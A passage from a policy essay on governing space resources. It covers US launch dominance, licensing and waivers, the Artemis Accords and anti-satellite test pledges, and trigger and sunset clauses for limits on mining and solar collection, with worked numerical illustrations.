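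His argument has become stronger since then. By July 2025, SpaceX was carrying 84% of the mass launched to orbit worldwide each year, on 55% of the launches, according to Contrary Research's *Breaking Down the Orbital Launch Market*. In Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, estimates that the United States could have around 99% of global launch capacity once Starship, SpaceX's reusable rocket, is flying.

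The estimate depends heavily on how much other countries' launch capacity grows. Suppose, for simplicity, that the other 16% of mass all travels on foreign rockets. American capacity would then have to grow about 19-fold to reach 99% of the total if foreign capacity stays the same, and nearly 190-fold if foreign capacity grows tenfold. China recovered the booster of an orbital rocket for the first time in the summer of 2026, and the Chinese start-up LandSpace did the same a few weeks later. A 99% American share is possible for a while, but it is unlikely to last through the 2030s unless something else holds China back.

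Even at 90%, American licensing would reach far beyond American companies. A country with no rockets of its own would usually have to launch its mining robots with an American company, and the FAA could review those robots before launch. A condition in American launch licences might then affect more missions than a treaty that 100 countries had joined without the United States. The condition would still have no direct effect on China or Russia, which can launch for themselves.

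This influence could also be brief. A launch licence applies only to things that leave Earth, and an industry that built new machines from lunar or asteroid material would need fewer and fewer launches. If 100 tonnes of equipment were enough to start such an industry, one or two Starship flights could carry it. The government would have to set the licence conditions before those flights. Afterwards, its influence would depend on the company still having staff, customers or suppliers on Earth.

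People disagree about whether the United States could go further and shut rivals out of space altogether. Parrack and Davidson discuss whether it could use its lead to "pull up the ladder", and how rivals might fight back, from interfering with satellites to attacking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but refrain from using it. That seems a reasonable forecast for normal times, but it is less reassuring if American leaders come to believe that whoever industrialises space first will keep it, or that China is about to overtake the United States on Earth.

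Debris looks like a poor way to keep anyone out of space. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a rough research note, estimates that even a very severe accidental build-up would raise the cost of each successful launch by only about 28%, because a rocket crosses the crowded orbits in minutes. According to the note, deliberate attempts to block launches with debris are a greater concern but would be hard to carry out quickly or in secret.

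Refusing to launch a competitor's equipment would be far easier than any of this, because it would need no weapons and American law already allows it on national security grounds. Advocates of stronger launch licensing should take seriously the risk that a power to stop one company from taking too much could also be used to keep poorer countries from getting anything.

### Repeal, waivers and relocation

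Some national space rules have changed quickly. The United Arab Emirates replaced its 2019 space law with *Federal Decree by Law No. (46) of 2023* (2023). It then replaced its 2023 rules on space resources with effect from 13 December 2025, according to UAE Legislation (2025). The American resource law has been more stable, but it gives companies rights that they would defend by lobbying against a limit on extraction.

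Suppose Congress adopted such a limit in 2027, and it had a two-in-three chance of surviving each presidential election. With a 2040 deadline, it would have to survive three elections, and its chance of lasting that long would be (2/3)³, or 30%, the same as in the invented example. With a 2034 deadline, it would have to survive only two, and its chance would be 44%. Short timelines therefore help national rules in two ways, because they can be ready early and don't have to last as long.

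A government can also leave a rule in place and exempt the companies that matter most. The Emirati law lets the chairman of the space agency's board set up a committee to exempt any operator from needing a permit or from meeting particular conditions. American law lets the Transportation Secretary waive launch requirements, including the licence itself, when this is in the public interest and doesn't endanger safety, national security or foreign policy. In a race with China, officials could easily decide that a waiver for the leading American company met that test. If governments had to publish every waiver, other countries would find out in time to object, though officials could still grant the waivers.

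Companies may also move to other countries. Luxembourg planned €100 million in support for the industry to attract them. Its government made agreements with firms including Planetary Resources and Deep Space Industries, two American asteroid-mining start-ups, according to JD Supra's *Luxembourg sets out to become a global hub*. By early 2019 other companies had bought both start-ups, and neither had mined anything. ispace, a Japanese company that builds lunar landers, has offices in Tokyo, Colorado and Luxembourg, so it already operates in three of the four countries with space resource laws.

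Moving abroad is much harder for a launch company than for a mining company that buys its launches from someone else. SpaceX would have to leave behind its launch sites, most of its engineers and its largest government customer. It would also face American export controls, which treat rockets much like weapons. A strict American rule would therefore be harder to avoid if it applied to whatever an American rocket carries, wherever the cargo's owner has its headquarters.

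Governments copy each other's space laws as well as compete with them. According to a French Senate report, a proposed space resources law takes its definition of a resource from American law. Copying has so far spread ownership rights, but a well-drafted limit could spread the same way, especially if the first country to adopt it had a large space industry.

The hardest problem may be regulating a company that the government depends on too much to punish. *New PPI Report Warns that the U.S. Rocket Launch Market is Heading* (Guenther, 2025) reports that SpaceX made more than 95% of American launches in 2024. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, the US military awarded SpaceX two agreements worth $6.45 billion together, one for tracking aircraft from orbit and one for relaying data. When the FAA accused SpaceX of breaking its licence conditions in two 2023 launches, it proposed fines of $633,009,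 about one ten-thousandth of the value of those agreements.

Withdrawing SpaceX's licence would be a serious punishment, but it would also ground much of the government's space programme. In June 2025, after President Trump threatened SpaceX's contracts, Elon Musk announced that the company would retire the capsule that carried NASA's astronauts to the space station. He took it back within hours, but the government had no American replacement ready.

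CSET's *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market* warns that a concentrated market reduces the government's bargaining power, and recommends policies that increase competition. Helping a second and third launch company survive might do more for resource allocation than adding another clause to SpaceX's licence, because the government could then enforce the clauses it already has.

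## Norms that already exist

A norm that states already accept needs no more time to finish, unlike a new treaty or law. In the relevance formula, its probability of being finished before the deadline is therefore 100%, and the only uncertainties are whether it will survive and how much influence it will have.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an existing norm has a 10% chance of surviving the transition and then changing what powerful actors do. Its relevance is 0.10 on every timeline. At a yearly hazard of 2%, the norm is less relevant than the invented UN agreement (0.167) and national clause (0.144). At 20%, it is more relevant than both, because the agreement has fallen to 0.027 and the clause to 0.096.

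Most of that 0.10 would exist without any advocacy, though. If a two-year campaign raised the norm's combined chance from 10% to 13%, then at a 10% hazard it would add 0.81 × 0.03, or about 0.024. A successful campaign for the clause would add 0.122, about five times as much. So strengthening a norm makes sense mainly if it is much cheaper than passing a law, or if the norm is in danger. Preventing a fall from 10% to 2% would be worth more than raising the chance to 13%.

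### How norms influence powerful actors

A norm is a shared expectation about how states or companies should behave, whether or not a law backs it. *The Next Space Security Norm* (Dickey, 2024) proposes criteria for choosing norms on military conduct in space. States have to believe that a norm's benefits to them outweigh its drawbacks. They also have to be able to see a breach, identify who was responsible, and recognise it as a breach without a "lawyerly reading of terms". Non-appropriation does badly on the last criterion because lawyers still disagree about whether mining violates it. Seeing a breach is less of a problem, because nobody could build a Dyson swarm in secret.

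Norms give negotiators a default to start from. For example, the disputed COPUOS sentence that extraction "does not inherently constitute" national appropriation repeats wording from the 2020 Artemis Accords. But a default matters much less if one country is so far ahead that it doesn't need an agreement.

Breaking a norm can also damage a country's reputation. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,800 trackable pieces of debris. Other governments condemned the test, but Russia suffered no obvious material loss. A country with a large technological lead would have even less to fear, because it would need less from other countries. Reputation would probably matter most in the years before the leader could supply its own chips, robots and energy. If early leads compound, those years may decide the outcome, so the threat of reputational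 damage could be useful even if it later stops mattering.

A norm also gives opponents a legal argument. A government that wants to impose sanctions on a company for taking an asteroid apart will find it easier to recruit allies if it can call the project illegal. Foreign opponents lose most of their influence once they can no longer threaten the leading country. Opponents inside that country may keep theirs for longer, because a legislator or a company's own lawyers can use the same argument without having to threaten the country.

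Norms depend least on the balance of power when they have become habits inside agencies. In July 2021 the US Defense Secretary issued five tenets for military operations in space, including due regard for others and limiting long-lived debris. The department later wrote them into its space policy. Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* describes the debris tenet as foreshadowing the pledge against anti-satellite tests that the United States made nine months later. Officials who follow such rules every day don't stop because a rival has become weaker. But their superiors can order them to stop, and if AI replaces most of the staff, the habit will last only if someone builds it into the new systems.

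### Non-appropriation since 1967

The norm against claiming territory in space came closest to being tested under a technological lead in 1969, when only the United States could land people on the Moon. Congress required Apollo astronauts to plant the American flag and no other, but specified that this was not a claim of sovereignty. The United States chose not to make a claim, even though no other country could have contested it on the spot. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the norm would hold, because the United States had nothing to gain from owning land it couldn't use.

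Countries without a lead have tried to get around the norm and failed. In 1976 eight equatorial states, including Colombia, Indonesia and Kenya, claimed the parts of geostationary orbit above their territory. They had a real grievance, because richer countries were filling the orbit first. Other governments rejected the claims, and the eight could not keep anyone's satellites out.

Since then the norm has shaped how governments describe what they want. The American law that lets companies own what they mine in space also disclaims sovereignty over any celestial body, and the Artemis Accords include a sentence meant mainly to explain why mining is compatible with Article II. Governments wouldn't include this language if they thought the norm no longer mattered. But a country could keep making the same disclaimers even if it controlled most of the material in the solar system.

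### The Artemis Accords

Eight countries signed the Accords on 13 October 2020: Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Vietnam became the 78th signatory on 28 October 2026 (NASA, 2026). The total has grown by about one country a month on average, but the last ten countries signed in about four months, after Botswana became the 68th signatory on 25 June (NASA, 2026).

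China and Russia have not signed the Artemis Accords. They lead a rival project to build a lunar research station, and American law has restricted NASA's cooperation with China since 2011. Some space lawyers see the Accords as an American attempt to gather support for one reading of the Outer Space Treaty. The spread of the resource clause suggests the attempt is working, at least among countries that want to cooperate with NASA.

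The principles in NASA's *The Artemis Accords* (2020) apply to the signatories' civil space agencies. Signatories also promise to take steps to ensure that anyone acting on their behalf complies. Most of the commitments would therefore not apply to a company mining on its own account, although its government would still have duties under the Outer Space Treaty.

Signatories to the Accords commit to informing the UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists about their resource extraction. This could be valuable if extraction grew quickly, because other countries would have warning. The Accords don't limit how much anyone may extract, and they include no arrangement for sharing the resources.

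They also introduce safety zones, areas around an operation where another country's activity could reasonably cause harmful interference. A country that sets up a zone should notify the others and explain its basis if asked. Signatories promise to respect reasonable zones by giving notice and coordinating before they operate inside one. Zones must be based on accepted scientific and engineering principles and end when the operation ends. They are not supposed to become territory, and everyone keeps free access to all areas of celestial bodies.

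These safeguards work reasonably well for a research base but badly for machines that copy themselves, because the operation never ends and the country running it is supposed to adjust the zone as the operation changes. Suppose one mine needs a zone with a radius of 1 km, which covers 3.14 km². The Moon's surface is about 38 million km², so 12 million such zones would cover it. Reaching that number from one mine takes 23.5 doublings, or just under two years at a doubling a month. Each zone might be reasonable by itself, but the Accords have no rule about the total.

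The Accords also leave out some of the places that matter most in the long run. *The Artemis Accords and International Space Law* notes that they cover the Moon, Mars, comets and asteroids, along with certain orbits and the routes between them. They don't cover anything beyond the solar system. They also don't cover Mercury, which Armstrong and Sandberg's model uses as the raw material for a Dyson swarm, so a signatory could dismantle the planet without operating anywhere the Accords apply.

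### Pledges not to destroy satellites in tests

On 18 April 2022, the United States became the first country to promise not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly from Earth straight to their target. Canada followed in May. By October 2023, 37 states had made the pledge, according to Secure World Foundation's *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (2023). The pledge gained support much faster than anything COPUOS has produced since the Outer Space Treaty.

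Then the growth almost stopped. Secure World Foundation's *Multilateral Space Security Initiatives* (2023) lists 38 states as of November 2024, only one more than 13 months earlier. Of the first 37, 27 were members of the European Union, so the early growth was fast partly because Washington could reach many governments through one set of allies. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 for a resolution calling on all states to make the commitment, but only about a quarter as many had made it by November 2024. Six months after the vote, SpaceNews reported that advocates were still working to recruit more states.

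| Norm | First adopted | Later counts | Important absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artemis Accords | October 2020, 8 states | 68 in June 2026, 78 in October 2026 | China, Russia |
| No destructive direct-ascent tests | April 2022, 1 state | 37 in October 2023, 38 in November 2024 | China, Russia, India |
| No first placement of weapons in space | October 2004, 1 state | 37 in October 2025 | United States |

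The test pledge is weaker than the number of pledging states suggests, because only one of the 38, the United States, has ever carried out such a test. The only other countries that have done so are Russia, China and India, and none of them has made the pledge. Russia and China voted against the UN resolution, and India abstained.

Compliance is also less impressive than it appears. The United States has complied, but Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* notes that it last destroyed a satellite with a missile in 2008, 14 years before the pledge. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) described the pledge as largely codifying existing practice. The pledge also allows countries to develop the missiles, test them without hitting a satellite, and use them in a war.

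A breach of Russia's pledge, the last in the table, would be hard to detect. Russia promised in 2004 not to be the first to place weapons in outer space. According to the Secure World Foundation, some evidence suggests that it tested weapons in orbit in 2017, 2019 and 2021. But a satellite that approaches another could be inspecting it or practising an attack, and outsiders often can't tell which. By contrast, a missile that shatters a satellite leaves debris that many countries can track.

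The test pledge probably spread quickly because it suits almost everyone. Debris threatens all satellites, including those of the country that created the debris, and the Secure World Foundation argues that anti-satellite missiles have limited military value. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) similarly argues that a ban would serve every country active in space. A limit on taking resources would be different, because the leader would have to give up what it was racing to get. The pledge reached 37 states in 18 months, though the other countries with the missiles did not join, and that is probably a very optimistic guide to how fast a resource limit could spread.

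### From kilograms to asteroids

Sputnik, an 84 kg satellite that the Soviet Union launched in 1957, passed over many countries without their permission, and their governments did not object. This became an accepted freedom to fly satellites over any country, which satellite operators still depend on. Few people would want to reverse this, but it shows that governments can settle a very large question by not objecting to a small case.

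Stone's point about asteroid samples suggests the same thing could happen with resources. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, treaty interpreters should consider later practice that establishes the parties' agreement about a treaty's meaning. The Apollo missions brought back 382 kg of lunar rock and soil, which the United States has treated as its own ever since. A government defending a much larger operation could cite this as evidence that Article II has never prohibited removing material.

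OSIRIS-REx returned about 122 grams from the asteroid Bennu, which has a mass of roughly 73 million tonnes. Taking all of Bennu would require 600 billion times as much, or about 39 doublings. If each mission took twice as much as the last, no mission would look very different from the one before it, and a company could reasonably ask why the rules had changed just as it became successful.

Opponents would have a decent legal argument that governments had no reason to object to someone taking a small sample of dust, so their silence doesn't establish agreement about a whole asteroid. States that disagree can also say so. But objecting gets harder as companies invest more, and by the time the amounts taken are alarming, other governments may have lost the power to do anything about it.

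In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill proposes advocating early for norms on small-scale uses of space resources that would still be desirable at a large scale. His example is settling which private uses would violate the Outer Space Treaty. He also suggests teaching space law experts about the intelligence explosion and starting a public discussion of large-scale use, so that negotiators later have some defaults. Acting early is attractive because hardly anyone has much to lose yet. For example, a company that hopes to sell a few tonnes of lunar ice has little reason to fight a rule about dismantling asteroids.

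How much a norm against appropriation restricted mining would depend on where governments set the limit. If they agreed that removing more than 1% of any celestial body counts as appropriation, the limit on Bennu would be 730,000 tonnes, which no mining company would reach for a long time. A fixed limit of, say, 1,000 tonnes would be easier to check but would face resistance much sooner. The percentage rule would also let a company take 1% of every asteroid in the belt, and it doesn't apply to sunlight. But it meets Dickey's requirement that people can recognise a breach without a lawyer.

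Governments might settle the question the wrong way. MacAskill himself describes the American position as very permissive, and 78 countries have already endorsed the Accords' sentence on extraction. If advocates push for an answer now, they may get a statement that no private use breaches the treaty. Opponents of a future grab would then lose the legal argument that today's ambiguity gives them. Starting with expert discussion and a few clear examples, such as the removal of an entire asteroid, may be safer than asking COPUOS for a general ruling.

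### Is the restraint eroding?

The astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan argue that the Outer Space Treaty depends on goodwill that is running out, and they see states increasingly turning to agreements outside it. Although they compare it to the League of Nations, they still call the treaty "our best option to date".

The argument about outside agreements is weaker than the rest. Signatories of the most prominent one, the Artemis Accords, repeatedly reaffirm the Outer Space Treaty and promise to contribute to the work at COPUOS. The Accords may change how states interpret the treaty, but the signatories are not abandoning it.

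The evidence of erosion is stronger for weapons. CNA's *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026) reports that the United States acknowledged in September 2026 that it was operating weapons in orbit. In December, the Pentagon accused China of recently testing a space-based weapon, according to Euronews' *China recently conducted space weapon test, Pentagon says* (2026). Neither event necessarily breaks the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit but allows other weapons there. Dickey mentions a more direct threat to the treaty: reports in 2024 that Russia was close to launching an orbital weapon that would violate it.

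Countries still show some restraint in attacking satellites. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report*, which covers 13 countries, found that only non-destructive methods were being used in active conflicts, such as jamming, which blocks a satellite's signals without damaging it. But the report also discusses a possible new Chinese interceptor missile, so China, which is outside the test pledge, may be improving its ability to destroy satellites.

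A state could put weapons in orbit without violating non-appropriation, which governs ownership of bodies such as asteroids. But advocates should worry that governments dropped their restraint once they thought it put them at a military disadvantage. If governments come to believe that space resources will decide who dominates on Earth, they will probably think about non-appropriation in the same way.

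The usual argument that the Outer Space Treaty will last is that it has survived almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of its chances. If something has survived *n* years and we knew nothing beforehand about its yearly chance of failing, its chance of surviving another *m* years is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The treaty entered into force 59 years ago, so its chance of lasting ten more is 60/70, or 86%. If only the 11 years since the first American space mining law count as a real test, the chance is 12/22, or 55%.

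Even 55% may be too high for a fast transition, because breaking the rule would then be worth far more. The treaty itself, however, is likely to stay in force long after it stops limiting behaviour, because governments can interpret it more loosely, which is less damaging to them than withdrawing.

### Permissive norms can last too

The durability that advocates rely on also applies to norms they dislike. The freedom to use space is as old as the ban on appropriating it. Barentine and Venkatesan expect the language of the Outer Space Treaty to favour whoever arrives first, because latecomers have to avoid interfering with existing operations. Safety zones could reinforce that advantage.

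A permissive norm may even last longer than a norm of restraint. One major violation can destroy a norm of restraint, because other countries then have little reason to hold back. Declining to use a permission doesn't violate it, so if half the world's governments chose not to mine asteroids, the freedom to mine them would be just as strong. The companies using that freedom would also lobby to keep it.

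A norm can also come to permit something without anyone deciding to allow it. The Outer Space Treaty and the ITU's rules both address harmful interference, yet countries frequently jam each other's satellite signals. Dickey suggests that a norm tolerating jamming may have developed because states have long struggled to enforce those rules. If governments also fail to respond strongly to the first large mining projects, a norm allowing such projects could develop too, regardless of what Article II of the treaty was meant to prevent.

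## Rules with triggers and expiry dates

Governments could decide how to respond to the first large mining projects before anyone starts one. They don't know when those projects will come, but a trigger clause can keep a rule from taking effect until a stated condition holds. They also don't know what a sensible rule would look like by then, so they can add a sunset clause, which ends the rule on a set date unless someone renews it.

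The invented wording below shows how each device could work in a treaty, a statute or a declaration.

| | Trigger clause | Sunset clause |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Once solar collectors beyond Earth orbit produce 1 gigawatt in total, parties shall authorise no more of them until they have agreed how to share the sunlight. | This limit ends after ten years unless two-thirds of the parties renew it. |
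| Statute | Once the Energy Secretary certifies that collectors have reached 1 gigawatt, the FAA shall refuse any launch that would add to them. | Every licence to mine a celestial body ends after ten years, and the holder must apply again. |
| Declaration | Our governments will meet within 30 days of collectors reaching 1 gigawatt. | We will reconsider this declaration in 2030. |

A treaty limit could take effect without another negotiation, but it would bind only the countries that had joined. A statute carries penalties, but an official has to certify that the condition holds. A president who dislikes the limit can appoint someone who won't certify it. Leaders could issue a declaration at a single summit, but this one commits them only to hold discussions.

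In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that limits on space resources could take effect either when an intelligence explosion starts or when the space economy reaches 1% of Earth's. He thinks proposals for governing space expansion could be popular if the relevant people discussed them seriously. He presumes they don't because they see almost no chance of very rapid expansion within 10 to 30 years.

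That scepticism can make a rule with a trigger easier to agree on. A government that expects the condition never to be met expects to give up nothing by agreeing, and one that thinks it will be met may still agree while nobody knows who will be ahead. But a government that considers the whole subject science fiction has little reason to spend its negotiators' time on it.

### Testing the 1% trigger

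Space Foundation's *The State of the Global Space Economy* (2026) puts the space economy at $686 billion in 2025, or 0.59% of world output of about $117 trillion. Brookings' *Artemis II and the rapid rise of a global space economy* (2026) gives $613 billion for 2025, roughly half a percent, but the 12% growth Space Foundation reports implies that this was the 2024 figure.

If the space economy kept growing 12% a year and world output grew 5% a year in dollar terms, the space economy's share of world output would reach 1% in about 2033. If the space economy instead grew at its five-year average of 9.8%, with the same growth in world output, its share would reach 1% in about 2037.

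This could happen without any mining. Navigation services and ground equipment, including phone maps and car receivers, brought in $419.8 billion, more than three-fifths of the total. Commercial lunar activities brought in $364 million, the combined revenue of three companies that build landers, and servicing and manufacturing in orbit added $304 million. These last two categories are the closest to off-world industry, and together they make up about 0.1% of the space economy.

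A drafter could count only those two categories, but then the trigger might fire too late. Those categories would have to grow about 1,750-fold to reach 1% of today's world output. That is almost 11 doublings, which would take 11 months at one doubling a month. The Space Foundation did not publish its 2025 figures until July 2026, by which time an industry doubling every month would have grown more than 100-fold since the end of 2025.

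The trigger might also never fire. If industry on Earth and in space both doubled every year, the ratio between them would stay the same however large both became. A company that built collectors for its own use and used the power to build more might have almost no revenue to count.

### Better measures

Physical quantities avoid most of these problems. The simplest candidates are the mass of material that machines process off Earth and the power that collectors produce there.

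| Trigger | What could set it off needlessly | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Space economy reaches 1% of Earth's | Growth in phone navigation and other services on Earth | Industry that uses its own output |
| 1,000 tonnes of material processed off Earth in a year | A lunar base piling up soil as a radiation shield | Collectors launched from Earth |
| 1 gigawatt collected beyond Earth orbit | A large but harmless research base | Mines that run on nuclear power |
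| Off-world power doubles within a year, once above 1 gigawatt | One big project coming online | Slow, steady accumulation by one owner |

Power is probably the best single measure, because almost any industry needs it and large collectors are hard to hide. At about Earth's distance from the Sun, generating a gigawatt would take about three square kilometres of panels at 25% efficiency, roughly a thousand times the area of the International Space Station's. Mass is harder to check from a distance. Inspections would help, and the United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979) provides a precedent, since it opens all lunar facilities to visits by other parties on reasonable notice.

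A gigawatt threshold also leaves some time to respond. The Sun's output is about 58 doublings above a gigawatt, so a swarm capturing a thousandth of it is about 48 doublings away. Reaching that point would take four years if capacity doubled every month, but only 11 months if it doubled every week.

Earth orbit needs a separate threshold because of orbital data centres. In January 2026, SpaceX filed plans for up to a million data-centre satellites, with the first launches expected in 2027. If each satellite collected 100 kilowatts, 10,000 would reach a gigawatt. A limit that took effect at one gigawatt would face fierce opposition from AI companies, and the satellites would still depend on rockets that governments license. A threshold of 200 gigawatts, about 1% of humanity's energy use, would make more sense.

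If Davidson is right that growth on Earth could settle the contest, no measure of activity in space would give warning, because the deadline could pass before anyone had built a collector. Only a trigger based on AI or on industry on Earth would fire in time, which is a good reason to take MacAskill's intelligence explosion trigger seriously.

It is hard to decide when an intelligence explosion has begun. If a treaty had set its trigger at a doubling in the rate of AI progress, governments would already be arguing about whether METR's uncertain estimate for Anthropic met it, without being able to see most of the evidence.

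Electricity generation would be easier to measure. A treaty could use, for example, the first year in which any large country's generation grew by more than 25%, since Binder's model has generation doubling in four years and then in two. This trigger would fire later than a good AI trigger, but well before large-scale construction in space. Drafters could also adopt whatever threshold governments choose for starting an emergency convention on AI, to avoid settling the definition twice.

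### Triggers that already exist

The Moon Agreement's trigger applies when mining "is about to become feasible", but the text sets no numerical threshold and doesn't explain who decides when that point has arrived. A mining company can therefore tell investors that its plans are feasible while telling regulators that they are experimental. The agreement also put the question of a review on the General Assembly's agenda for 1994, ten years after it came into force, but the text hasn't changed.

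Deep-seabed mining has a clearer trigger. The International Seabed Authority regulates mining in international waters. When a country tells the authority that it intends to apply for a mining permit, the authority's council has two years to finish the rules. Nauru gave notice in June 2021. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–28 July 2023* (2023), the deadline expired on 9 July 2023, and the rules were not ready.

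Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the council again failed to finish the deep-sea mining rules in July 2026 and will resume work in March 2027. The authority has been working on them since 2014, and its members still disagree about how to share the financial benefits.

Nobody disputed that Nauru's notice had started the clock, so the trigger worked. But it only started a negotiation, and the deadline didn't make the countries agree. A trigger that only starts talks gives countries already building a reason to stall. A trigger for space resources should therefore bring a limit into force automatically, leaving countries to negotiate when to relax it. Those that wanted to build would then have a reason to reach agreement quickly.

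### Travel and claims beyond the solar system

MacAskill also suggests adding a small clause to any new space law or treaty that would make travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of resources there, conditional on international agreement. Another version would allow such travel only for verified scientific purposes. He thinks an advocate could get the clause included without much pushback.

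The clause would fill a gap. The Outer Space Treaty bans national appropriation anywhere in space but doesn't restrict travel to other stars, and the Moon Agreement covers only bodies within the solar system.

A ban on leaving the solar system would need careful drafting, though. Five spacecraft, including the two Voyagers, are on their way out, so a ban without an exception for science would have prohibited some of NASA's most admired missions. The edge of the solar system is also hard to define. In 2012, Voyager 1 left the bubble of particles that the Sun blows around itself, but it will need roughly 30,000 years to get past the Oort cloud, a distant shell of comets. A rule covering any craft fast enough to escape the Sun's gravity would be clearer, and inspectors could apply it before launch.

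The scientific exception could become a loophole. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) describes Breakthrough Starshot, a concept for sending hundreds to thousands of tiny probes towards Alpha Centauri by laser. Inspectors would have to make sure that none of the probes carried machinery for building a settlement, because nobody could check after launch. 80,000 Hours suggests requiring uncrewed missions to be able to respond to messages from Earth. That might allow governments to call off a mission, but an order would take more than four years to reach even the nearest star, and the owner might have set the probe to ignore it.

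Stone wants a complete ban on interstellar travel until people have worked out how to govern a galaxy. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (Stone, 2025) argues that with enough independent star systems, one will eventually start a disaster that destroys the rest, for example by releasing self-copying weapons. If each of a million systems had a one-in-a-million chance of doing this in a given century, the chance that at least one did would be 63%. Several of the disasters Stone describes depend on speculative physics, but self-copying weapons don't.

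A breach of the clause might not be final. Stone points out that a mission launched in the next couple of decades would be slow, so a faster one could leave many years later and still catch up. That would not help against probes travelling near the speed of light.

The clause has a good chance of adoption because hardly anyone expects to travel to another star soon. But it may have little influence if, as Stone expects, the contest for the Sun's energy decides who can reach other stars. It would matter most if several powers shared the solar system and each could stop the others from launching.

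### Intelsat's temporary terms

In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat to build a global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains how they agreed within two years of the American law that started the process. The United States had a large technological lead and received 60.1% of the votes. Important decisions also needed some allied votes, but the American share could never fall below 50.5%.

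The Europeans accepted this partly because the terms were temporary. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could hope for a better deal later. Negotiations for permanent terms began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share of the votes at 40% and took management of the system away from an American company.

The United States had tried to make the temporary terms last as long as possible. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) had no true sunset clause. It aimed for a replacement by 1 January 1970 but kept the old terms in force until the new ones were ready, which took three years longer than planned.

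The temporary terms lasted eight and a half years from signature to replacement. If the deadline for space resources has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, with the same risk each year, it has about a 45% chance of arriving before a similar agreement is replaced. Starting the second round of talks after one year and finishing them two years later would cut this to 19%. Even then, nobody should agree to temporary terms on space resources that they couldn't accept permanently.

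The bigger problem is that the bargain may not work when the leader is pulling ahead. Forethought notes that the United States might be less willing to give up later influence over advanced AI if its dominance were going to increase. Its rivals would also have a reason to refuse, because they would have less bargaining power in the second round. They should insist on a minimum share that the second round can't reduce.

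Intelsat's founders did something similar by setting conditions for the permanent agreement in advance. It had to be open to every ITU member, give all its parties a say in policy, and protect the signatories' investments. The last condition would be dangerous to copy because it could protect every mine and collector that the leader had built in space under the temporary terms.

### What should expire, and when

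MacAskill favours sunset clauses for decisions that people aren't yet wise enough to make, and gives the use of space resources as an example. He suggests that major new laws and institutions should need reauthorisation after a period such as 20 years. Thomas Jefferson similarly thought that every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years".

Twenty years could be far too long, because an economy that doubles every year grows a millionfold in that time. MacAskill suggests measuring the period in computation instead. Suppose a law expires once the world's computers have done as much work as they would do in 20 years at today's rate. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the law lasts just over three years. A company that opposed the law could make it expire sooner by running useless computations, although this would be expensive.

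The effect of letting a rule expire matters even more than the expiry date. If a limit on mining expires, companies can mine without limit, so the country with the most mining equipment only has to block renewal to benefit. A company whose mining licence expires has to stop mining, which gives it a strong reason to negotiate. Advocates should therefore seek fixed expiry dates for permissions, but let limits continue until governments agree on a replacement, as Intelsat's temporary terms did.

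Regulators may not enforce an expiry date against an important company. Amazon's American licence required it to launch 1,600 internet satellites, but it had launched just over 300 by mid-2026, and the FCC gave it a waiver.

### Locking in bad rules

80,000 Hours says that setting rules for space now could lock in worse ones than people would come up with later. Sunset clauses are the obvious answer. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* similarly proposes explicitly temporary governance for the first project to build human-level AI, which could turn into a world government. Permanent arrangements would be left until later.

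Whether a sunset clause helps depends on who controls the renewal. Suppose a rule has a 60% chance of being good, worth 1 if it lasts, and a 40% chance of being bad, worth −1 if it lasts. If the rule is permanent, its expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it comes up for renewal instead, and sensible governments renew 80% of good rules and 30% of bad ones, its expected value rises to 0.48 − 0.12 = 0.36. But if one dominant country controls the renewal, it might keep only 20% of the good rules and 90% of the bad ones, because the bad ones suit it. The expected value would then fall to 0.12 − 0.36 = −0.24.

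These numbers are invented, and they make the permanent rule look better than it is, because a dominant country could break that too. Still, they suggest that a sunset clause is a poor safeguard if it expires after one country has become dominant. A renewal date in 2030 would be much safer than one in 2045.

A dominant country could also ignore a trigger. Something close to this is already happening with seabed mining. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, holds exploration contracts from the International Seabed Authority through two subsidiaries. In 2025, another subsidiary applied under a 1980 US law for American permits covering many of the same areas. The company expects a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

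The United States never joined the treaty that created the authority, and 45 countries have called for a moratorium or precautionary pause on this kind of mining. The authority opened an inquiry into whether the company was breaking its contracts, but in July 2026 it extended one of those contracts for five years. According to Mongabay, members of its council criticised the decision. The case also shows why a threshold should apply to the total for all companies, since a company with its own limit could create another subsidiary whenever it got close.

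A trigger is more likely to work against a powerful country if it fires while that country still depends on others. MacAskill notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have essential or nearly essential parts of the supply chain for advanced chips, and that chip factories are slow to build. If those four adopted laws that stopped chip-related exports to any country exceeding an agreed limit in space, the leading country could not veto the cutoff. It could still threaten them, or build its own factories first, so the trigger would have to fire within the few years when losing those imports would hurt.

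## Trained people

Every trigger clause depends on people to certify that its condition holds and to enforce the limit. Advocates can try to ensure that some of those people have already thought about large-scale use of space, by training newcomers or teaching people already in those jobs.

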